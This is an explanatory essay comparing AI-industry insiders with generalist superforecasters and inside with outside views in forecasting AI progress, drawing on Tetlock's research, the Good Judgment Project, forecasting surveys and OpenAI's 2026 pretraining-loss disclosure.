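# How forecasters' backgrounds and their use of inside or outside views shape forecasts of AI progress

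## What separates insiders from generalists, and inside from outside views

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how this will affect work, science and the economy. Researchers collect them through surveys, tournaments and public websites, usually as probabilities or dates. The answers depend a good deal on who gives them. Insiders work in the AI field, above all at the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. Generalists may know little about AI, but organisers pick them because they have forecast well on many subjects. The answers also depend on whether forecasters reason from the particulars of AI itself, which psychologists call the inside view, or from how similar things turned out in the past, which is the outside view.

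In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 domain experts and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with top accuracy records. It asked them when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the domain experts 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the experts had given it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had.

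### Kinds of forecaster

"Expert" can mean several different people. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that began in June 2025, draws on four professions and sets their forecasts beside those of superforecasters and the US public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe who took part in its first three rounds:

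| Group | Respondents | Where the organisers looked |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Top-cited authors on AI; authors of the best-rated papers at leading conferences |
| AI industry employees | 76 | Contributors to frontier models; staff of heavily funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Top-cited authors on AI and technology; a US panel of leading economists; conferences on the economics of AI |
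| Policy researchers | 119 | Research staff at institutions such as RAND and Brookings |
| Superforecasters | 60 | The list that the company Good Judgment Inc. keeps |
| Members of the public | 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies |

Only the computer scientists and the industry employees are insiders in the sense used here. Economists and policy researchers know about AI's effects or the rules for it, but mostly do not build it. Only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The organisers also sorted people by current employer, so a scientist found through a famous academic paper counts as industry if they have since joined a lab. Most older surveys of "AI experts" drew on a narrower group, people who had published at AI and computer science conferences.

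The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, held from 2011 to 2015. The project recruited thousands of online volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% superforecasters (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Strong performers on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, can also earn the title. The tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitical events less than a year away. Being a superforecaster therefore indicates a strong record on that sort of question, but not necessarily skill at forecasting AI.

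The crowd on a forecasting platform can mix lab researchers, superforecasters and hobbyists, because nobody hand-picks the participants. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, opens its seasonal Cup to "forecasters new and experienced" and combines their answers into a single Community Prediction.

AI systems now make forecasts too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes such a system as usually a frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts and tools. Cassi AI's system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent information and filters it, has several models forecast, and then has another model review their reasoning and produce the final number. In July 2026, that system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench,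 a test of forecasting skill, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. However, a live contest had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a gap well within what chance could produce.

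These systems are generalists by selection, since they earned their standing on questions about many subjects. They are clearly suited to the outside view, because language models are good at looking up large amounts of data and working out base rates. It is less clear how far their skill extends beyond ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts ("if this happens, how likely is that?") among the remaining challenges.

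### Inside and outside views

The standard illustration of inside and outside views appears in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, and the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the passage. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, each member wrote down an estimate of how long the team would need to finish a complete draft, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

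Kahneman then asked a colleague, an expert in curriculum development, how other teams had fared from a comparable stage. After a long silence, the expert said that about 40% had eventually given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. The expert couldn't think of anything that favoured this team over the others, and thought it was, if anything, slightly below average in resources and potential. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

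The members based their first estimates on the inside view. As Kahneman later explained in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, they knew how many chapters they had planned and how long the first two had taken, and they projected that pace forward, adding perhaps a few months as a margin. They could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic troubles that delayed the work. Any one such mishap is improbable, but there are many of them. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

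A forecaster taking the outside view picks a reference class instead of working from the list. Here the class is teams that wrote a curriculum from scratch, and the forecaster takes its base rate: 40% failed, and the rest needed seven to ten years. The forecaster starts from that base rate and can then adjust it using knowledge of the particular case. Kahneman called the match with the team's eight-year finish "surely a fluke" and did not count it as evidence for the method. The more modest claim is that a well-chosen class indicates roughly where the answer lies and sometimes shows that the inside estimate is far off.

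The distinction goes back to a paper that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, which had circulated two years earlier as a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. There Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach. They separated singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information and the sales of other novels are distributional. They did not want forecasters to throw the singular information away. A good prediction, they argued, falls between the class average and the value that matches one's impression of the case, and the less predictable the outcome, the closer it should sit to the average. One simple way to write this is:

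forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r runs from 0, where impressions carry no information about results, to 1, where they predict results perfectly. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 5,000 copies on average and an editor's enthusiasm suggests 25,000. If r is 0.3, the forecast is 5,000 + 0.3 × 20,000, or 11,000 copies.

In the same report, Kahneman and Tversky described a limit on the method that retellings tend to omit. They held that many problems are "essentially unique", with little or no distributional information available. One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukemia. For such problems, they wrote, the expert has to rely on singular information alone. Much of the argument over AI forecasts is about whether AI is one of these problems.

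Trend extrapolation, which continues a measured series at its past rate, fits neither label cleanly. Kahneman treated the team's projection from its first two chapters as part of the inside view. Kokotajlo takes an earlier study by Tetlock, in which simple extrapolations beat all the human experts, as strong evidence for the outside view. Both readings make sense, because a trend is a record of past outcomes, but those outcomes belong to the case the forecaster is trying to predict. For AI, where long series of test scores exist, it is safer to treat trend extrapolation as a separate method.

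### Who forecasts and how they reason

Whether a forecaster is an insider or a generalist is a separate question from whether they take the inside or the outside view. In the curriculum story, one expert took both views. In Kahneman's later account, that expert, Seymour Fox, first handed in an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's, then a few minutes later estimated seven to ten years. Fox had learned nothing in between; Kahneman had merely asked a different question. The group needed a domain expert to supply the base rate, and Fox could do so because he knew how the other teams had fared.

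All four combinations are possible. Suppose a researcher at an AI company faced the Olympiad question in 2022. Taking the inside view, the researcher might consider which kinds of proof current models got wrong, what new training method colleagues were trying, and how much computing power the company planned to use. The same insider could instead take the outside view and count how many years models had taken to match human scores on earlier mathematics tests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, gives a reason to think insiders could do this well. Individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been strikingly regular. So have some trends in AI performance, which experts could use in their predictions.

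A superforecaster with no background in AI could take the outside view by asking how often announced technical challenges of this difficulty are met within three years. They could also build a causal model in which a lab has to make a serious attempt, its system has to solve enough of the problems, and the graders have to accept the proofs. If those steps get probabilities of 80%, 30% and 90%, each conditional on the previous step succeeding, the product is about 22%. Building such a model is consistent with how generalists forecast. Tetlock's advice, in Kokotajlo's summary, is to anchor on the outside view, then adjust with the inside view, and to look for the causal forces that pull in different directions. This is why specialists who build detailed causal models are useful to superforecasters.

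In practice, insiders tend to take inside views and generalists tend to take outside views. Kahneman and Tversky warned that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, can hide the relevance of other cases, and both are true of people who work at AI labs. The Good Judgment Project trained many of its volunteers to use comparison classes. So when insiders and generalists disagree about AI, they usually differ in both knowledge and method, and we can't tell from the size of the gap which difference caused it.

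### How forecasts are scored and combined

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the two Olympiad figures are treated as simple yes-or-no forecasts, the scores are:

Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955  
Domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

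A perfect forecast gets a Brier score of 0, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The original version of the score, which the IARPA tournament used, doubles these numbers for yes-or-no questions, so it runs from 0 to 2. Comparing scores across studies therefore requires checking which version each study used. Judging a forecaster also requires many questions, because an event correctly given a 2.3% chance still happens about one time in 43.

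Squaring the distance gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The forecaster's expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is smallest, at zero, when q equals p, so reporting a higher or lower number makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and LEAP ties part of its participants' rewards to such rules.

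Many questions about AI call for a number instead of a yes or no, often a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks used to test successive models. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of problems like those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days solving. LEAP asked participants to forecast the highest accuracy any AI model would reach on it by certain dates. Each participant gave three numbers. The middle one was their median forecast, the value they thought the result was equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

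Murphy and colleagues summarize a whole group's forecasts by taking the median of these middle numbers. When they write that the median expert expected 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, about half of the experts had a central estimate below 75% and about half above. The figure doesn't show how widely the experts' estimates varied. Researchers like the median because a few extreme answers barely move it. For example, five forecasts of 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of 15.6%. LEAP reports the mean where participants divide 100% among several scenarios, because the means still add up to 100% and the medians may not. Combining forecasts also tends to improve accuracy. On the XPT questions with known answers, across all subjects, the median forecast beat the typical individual by roughly one standard deviation.

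## The case for generalist forecasters

An organisation that wants to know when AI will manage some task could ask an AI researcher who has never kept score of their own predictions, or a superforecaster who has never trained a model. The argument for asking the superforecaster is that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, and that subject knowledge helps only up to a modest level, which a diligent newcomer can reach by reading. Specialists, on this view, also have theories to defend and careers that depend on those theories, so their forecasts drift away from the evidence. If this is right, the superforecaster already has the scarce skill and can quickly learn enough about AI, whereas the researcher can't easily get rid of a bias.

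Generalists can understand AI less well than researchers and still forecast it better, but only if their errors from ignorance are smaller than researchers' errors from overconfidence and attachment.

### Tetlock's study of experts

Much of the distrust of experts goes back to Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism and asked them for predictions both inside and outside their own fields, as WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* recounts. They had more than 12 years' experience on average, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), and gave 82,361 probability estimates over about two decades. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its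 position at the next election. The Long Now Foundation (2007) counts only 28,000 forecasts, probably because it treats each set of three probabilities as one forecast, which would make the two totals roughly agree.

Kokotajlo notes that many of the experts scored worse than random chance. A formal statistical model and simple extrapolation each beat every expert.

The better experts differed from the worse ones mainly in how they thought. Tetlock described the difference using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs" and "foxes". Hedgehogs know one big thing, stretch it to cover new subjects and feel sure of their forecasts. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand schemes and doubt that they can forecast well. The foxes scored higher, partly because they were less overconfident.

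AI researchers who are hedgehogs can be optimistic or pessimistic about progress. One might believe that more computing power will solve everything, another that language models lack some essential ingredient of intelligence. So if the field is full of hedgehogs, we should expect insiders' forecasts to be too confident, but not necessarily too early. There is also later evidence against the distinction between foxes and hedgehogs. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) asked participants in the Good Judgment Project to rate themselves on a scale from fox to hedgehog, and the ratings did not significantly predict accuracy. But a single self-rating is a crude measure, and most people may not know which type they are.

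Gavin Leech found that the main experiment in Tetlock's book compares specialists who have PhDs with PhD-holders from outside the precise area. Tetlock calls the outsiders "dilettantes", a word he defines only in the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts. People often remember the book as showing that gifted amateurs match experts, and Leech did too until he went back to it after writing a review of the evidence, Leech and Yagudin (2022), *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, similarly concludes that experts are bad at forecasting but others are worse.

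The book therefore supports the idea that knowledge brings diminishing returns among highly educated people. For AI, Tetlock's dilettante would be something like an economist or a chemist who follows AI. The book gives no reason to think that someone who knows nothing about AI would forecast its progress as well as a researcher.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts forecast badly, but there is evidence from the Good Judgment Project that some people forecast well. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without forecasting training. The most effective training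 took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into five teams of 12. These 60 people, drawn equally from the different experimental conditions, were the first superforecasters. The table shows average Brier scores from the second year, on the original 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

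| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Someone who gave every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.53 over the two years. The superforecasters scored about as well in the first week of a question as individuals working alone did in the last week, when the outcome was usually much easier to predict. They also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for forecasters on ordinary teams. Frequent updating must account for some of their advantage, but it can't explain much of their lead in the first week.

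Teamwork helped ordinary forecasters more, and more consistently, than training did. In the table, the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones in the first week. Still, training improved accuracy overall in both years, which is a good result for 45 minutes of training.

Relying on base rates could also mislead forecasters. One question asked whether a deadly confrontation involving government forces would happen in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams' scores on that question averaged 1.44, worse than the 1.31 average for untrained people working alone.

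To see what made the good forecasters good, the researchers split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. It is zero for a forecaster whose "70% likely" events happen 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Variability depends only on the questions. Someone who forecast the overall base rate for every question would have no calibration error, but also no resolution. Much of the superforecasters' lead came from resolution, so they were doing more than avoiding overconfidence.

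Luck can't explain results like these. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on average on the remaining questions, over almost two years. Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between a person's accuracy in one year and the next, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from year to year. Atanasov (2024) found that the advantage held both in polls and in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast.

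It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' success came from skill they brought with them. If the first year's winners had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* stresses that their scores did not fall back in either of two successive years. But the researchers had moved them into elite teams at the same time, and teamwork improves accuracy, so the second-year scores reflect both their own ability and the benefit of working together.

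### What knowledge added, and how far skill travels

Mellers and colleagues also tested the project's participants on current affairs with true-or-false questions, such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had formally settled their border dispute. Test scores had a correlation of −0.22 with Brier scores, which are lower for more accurate forecasts, so people who knew more tended to be more accurate. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy between people that knowledge accounted for, about 5%. Intelligence had the same correlation with Brier scores, and working in a team had a stronger one, −0.30.

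I think this is weaker evidence that knowledge adds little than it seems, because nearly everyone in the sample was well informed. The participants got about 80% of the test items right. When people differ little in what they know, knowledge can't explain much of the difference in how well they forecast. A quiz on world affairs is also a poor measure of the expertise people gain from years of work on the subject of a particular question.

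The claim that forecasting skill transfers between topics has better support, within limits. The researchers grouped the questions by region, format and length, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for a large share of the differences between forecasters. Those who did well on questions about the eurozone tended to do well on questions about China too. But all the questions were political or economic, and they were open for 109 days on average. Kokotajlo ranked the factors associated with accurate forecasting, placing past performance "in the same broad domain" first and domain expertise sixth, ahead of both training and use of the outside view.

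AI questions differ from the geopolitical ones on which superforecasters built their record. Murphy and colleagues report that most superforecasters earned the title in the IARPA tournament, so the record that qualifies them for today's AI panels is usually more than a decade old. Many AI questions also concern events much further ahead. According to Kokotajlo, geopolitical events seem fairly predictable up to two years out, but much less so at five, ten or twenty. Kokotajlo still expects the habits behind good forecasting to carry over to AI, because they look like general ways of finding the truth rather than tricks that work only in politics. That seems plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

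### Why AI insiders might lean towards fast progress

Another argument for generalists is that insiders are self-selected. People who expect AI to change the world soon have more reason to build a career in it than people who don't. Suppose half of all informed people expect human-level AI within 40 years, and only those who expect it within 20 join the field. A survey of the field would then give a much earlier date than a survey of informed people, even if nobody had learned anything by joining.

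Money and status could push forecasts in the same direction. Employees who own shares in an AI company gain when investors expect rapid progress, and bold predictions attract more attention. These incentives should matter most for public statements, since anonymous survey answers don't affect a respondent's wealth or reputation. Sceptics have incentives too, because a prominent critic of current methods loses standing if those methods succeed.

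Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for signs of such motives in old predictions by testing the suspicion that human-level AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. A date in that range is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's career. Their database contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

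Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Graphs of the two groups looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They also checked whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this idea, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

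The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached their prediction, but not who was an expert. One entry for the method was "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment. Exactly 62 predictions carried that label. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could end up among the non-experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between himself and Armstrong about what the data meant.

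Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. In this table, AGI researchers are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

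The numbers are small, as Armstrong warned, but they show the opposite of the original finding. The groups differ a good deal, and the people most committed to building human-level AI expect it soonest. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds the same ordering. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers ranged from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty among the least optimistic.

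AGI researchers might expect AI sooner than others do because optimists chose to work on AGI, because AGI researchers know something that others don't, or because they underestimate how long their own projects will take, as Kahneman's curriculum team did. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares these explanations and finds that they would all produce similar-looking graphs. The gaps between groups' forecasts can still put a rough upper limit on the bias from selection, though the limit is too high to rule out much. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection probably accounts for no more than the whole difference between groups, which is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

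Old failures can't settle the matter either. Fifteen of the predictions in the database had failed by 2012, but human-level AI had not arrived by then, so the failures could include predictions that were too early but none that were too late.

The AI field as a whole doesn't look wildly optimistic either. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. That is 24 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious, but the test is also very demanding. If selection and incentives distort insiders' forecasts, the effect is probably strongest among people at companies whose stated aim is to build such machines.

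Armstrong and Sotala's paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Drawing on earlier research into expertise, they noted that experts judge well when similar problems recur, feedback comes quickly and they can break a problem into parts. Predicting the date of human-level AI offers no repetition and almost no feedback. That is a good reason to distrust researchers' long-range dates, but it applies equally to superforecasters, who get no feedback on that date either.

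### Do top forecasters beat domain experts?

The evidence so far is indirect. A direct test would give the same questions to top forecasters and subject experts, combine each group's answers in the same way, and compare the scores. Leech and Yagudin searched for such studies in 2022 for their consultancy, Arb Research. They were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that top forecasters beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts, and most of those had serious flaws. In some, the experts had aims other than accuracy, and in others there were too few experts to produce a good combined forecast.

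In the best study reviewed, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters did about 3% better, a much smaller advantage than the generalists' reputation would suggest.

Their reputation owes a lot to another figure, which the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported in November 2013. He wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. The claim spread widely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* puts the margin at almost 30%, and Karvetski's (2021) *Superforecasters*, a white paper for Good Judgment, puts it at over 30%.

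To support generalist forecasters, people usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method had a Brier score of 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23, an improvement of 34.7% calculated from the unrounded scores. The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that superforecasters beat analysts.

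The project's score came from a pool of thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin first described it as a superforecaster result, but corrected their review after readers objected.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts traded in a market. The project used an algorithm that gave more weight to people with better records, relevant expertise and stronger test results, then "extremized" the combined forecast by pushing it towards 0 or 100%. Extremizing is meant to correct for forecasts that stay too close to 50% because each person has only part of the available information. One simple method is to convert the probability to odds and raise the odds to a power greater than 1. For example, a forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Squaring that gives 5.44, or a probability of about 84%.

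Such adjustments can make a large difference. The project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when each group traded in its own prediction market, but the plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* reports a separate experiment in which traders also stated their beliefs directly. With a good algorithm applied, those stated beliefs were at least as accurate as the market's prices. Leech and Yagudin therefore suspect that much of the gap would disappear if someone applied the project's algorithm to the analysts' forecasts. Nobody has published that comparison.

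The analysts may not have been experts on the questions they were forecasting, either. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. But the analysts were volunteers from a much larger workforce, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) suggests that people who enjoy numerical forecasting, and are good at it, were more likely to join. If so, the volunteers may have been better forecasters than the typical analyst.

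Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has conceded most of this. Two of its staff, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, wrote that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also don't know where Ignatius got his figure, since fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed when the column appeared. As an indirect comparison, they report that in the following year, superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts by 34.7%. This is suggestive, but the two comparisons come from different years and different questions.

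Good Judgment's broader reply to the review, written by Warren Hatch, is that "it isn't a matter of Superforecasters vs experts" and that the best results come from using both. Leech and Yagudin suggest something similar for AI, though with only 40% confidence. They propose finding competent machine-learning researchers who are keen to forecast and keeping the ones who turn out to be accurate.

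## The case for forecasters inside the AI field

Leech and Yagudin's proposal to recruit machine-learning researchers makes sense only if those researchers know something that a good generalist can't learn by reading. Researchers at the frontier companies clearly do. They use models months before release, hear about failed experiments, which companies rarely publish, and know roughly how much computing power the next model will get.

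Unequal access to evidence weakens the best argument for generalists. Tetlock's dilettantes probably kept up with the specialists because both groups could read much the same material. A superforecaster has less evidence about OpenAI's next model than an OpenAI researcher does. If the superforecaster's evidence is six months old, a researcher with this week's evidence can easily forecast better, even with less careful reasoning.

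Insiders may also know which obstacles AI is about to overcome. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, a researcher at OpenAI, partly attributes the suddenness of recent progress to reliability, as models make fewer errors at each step. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks, while one with 99.5% accuracy per step finishes 78%. To the public, the model seems to go from unreliable to useful in a single release, but someone who had watched the error rate fall week by week would have expected the change.

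Daily use of the models also helps insiders tell a meaningful benchmark from a poor one. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, asks models to fix problems in open-source software and uses automatic tests to judge the fixes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed. An engineer who reviews AI-written code every day might have guessed this. But now anyone can read METR's result, so the insiders' advantage shrinks whenever somebody runs a good public evaluation. It could grow again if such evaluations become harder to run, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports is happening.

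### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's previously private record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −log p. The published figure is the average loss over a test text, for which OpenAI used code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

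According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47%.

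In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one.

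The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this explanation, but notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series.

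### What outsiders could have known

Outsiders could have worked out the direction of this change, and some did. GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute (computing power) than its predecessor, which led to headlines that scaling was dead. But the research group Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need much more training compute than GPT-5, because companies had been expanding post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, at a rate they probably couldn't sustain for much more than a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, also said publicly that pretraining wasn't dead.

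After METR's analysis appeared, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explained the bend in the curve. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas, and then used computing power it already had. That would be a one-off catch-up, so the new rate wouldn't last.

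The explanation is plausible, but gw had already seen the curve. Before the curve was published, the same facts also fitted other explanations. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) noted reports that larger pretraining runs had disappointed. Most people blamed a shortage of good data, but the public evidence was equally consistent with low returns even on good data, in which case more computing power would have achieved little. Unlike a superforecaster, OpenAI's staff could run experiments to find out which explanation was right.

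Outsiders also could not measure the size of the change with their own experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to reconstruct six years of pretraining progress by combining each year's public training recipe with each year's public data. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, many millions of times fewer than a frontier run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Outsiders testing it at small scale would conclude that it hardly mattered.

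Public test scores didn't show the change either. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching change in the trend of its own index of AI capabilities or of Epoch's, both of which combine results from many tests.

That missing bend also makes the private figures less useful than they look. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet the models improved enormously, mostly through post-training. On Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5 scores 150, OpenAI's best result rose from 147 in April 2025 to 155 that December. An insider who measured progress by loss would have been far too pessimistic.

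Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same pretraining loss still improved about 52% as fast as the best such models did overall. These gains must have come from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of closed companies' models.

Insiders have inside knowledge only of their own company. Pachocki hesitated to publish because the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", which implies that researchers elsewhere didn't have that picture. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and wrote that labs rarely share such data.

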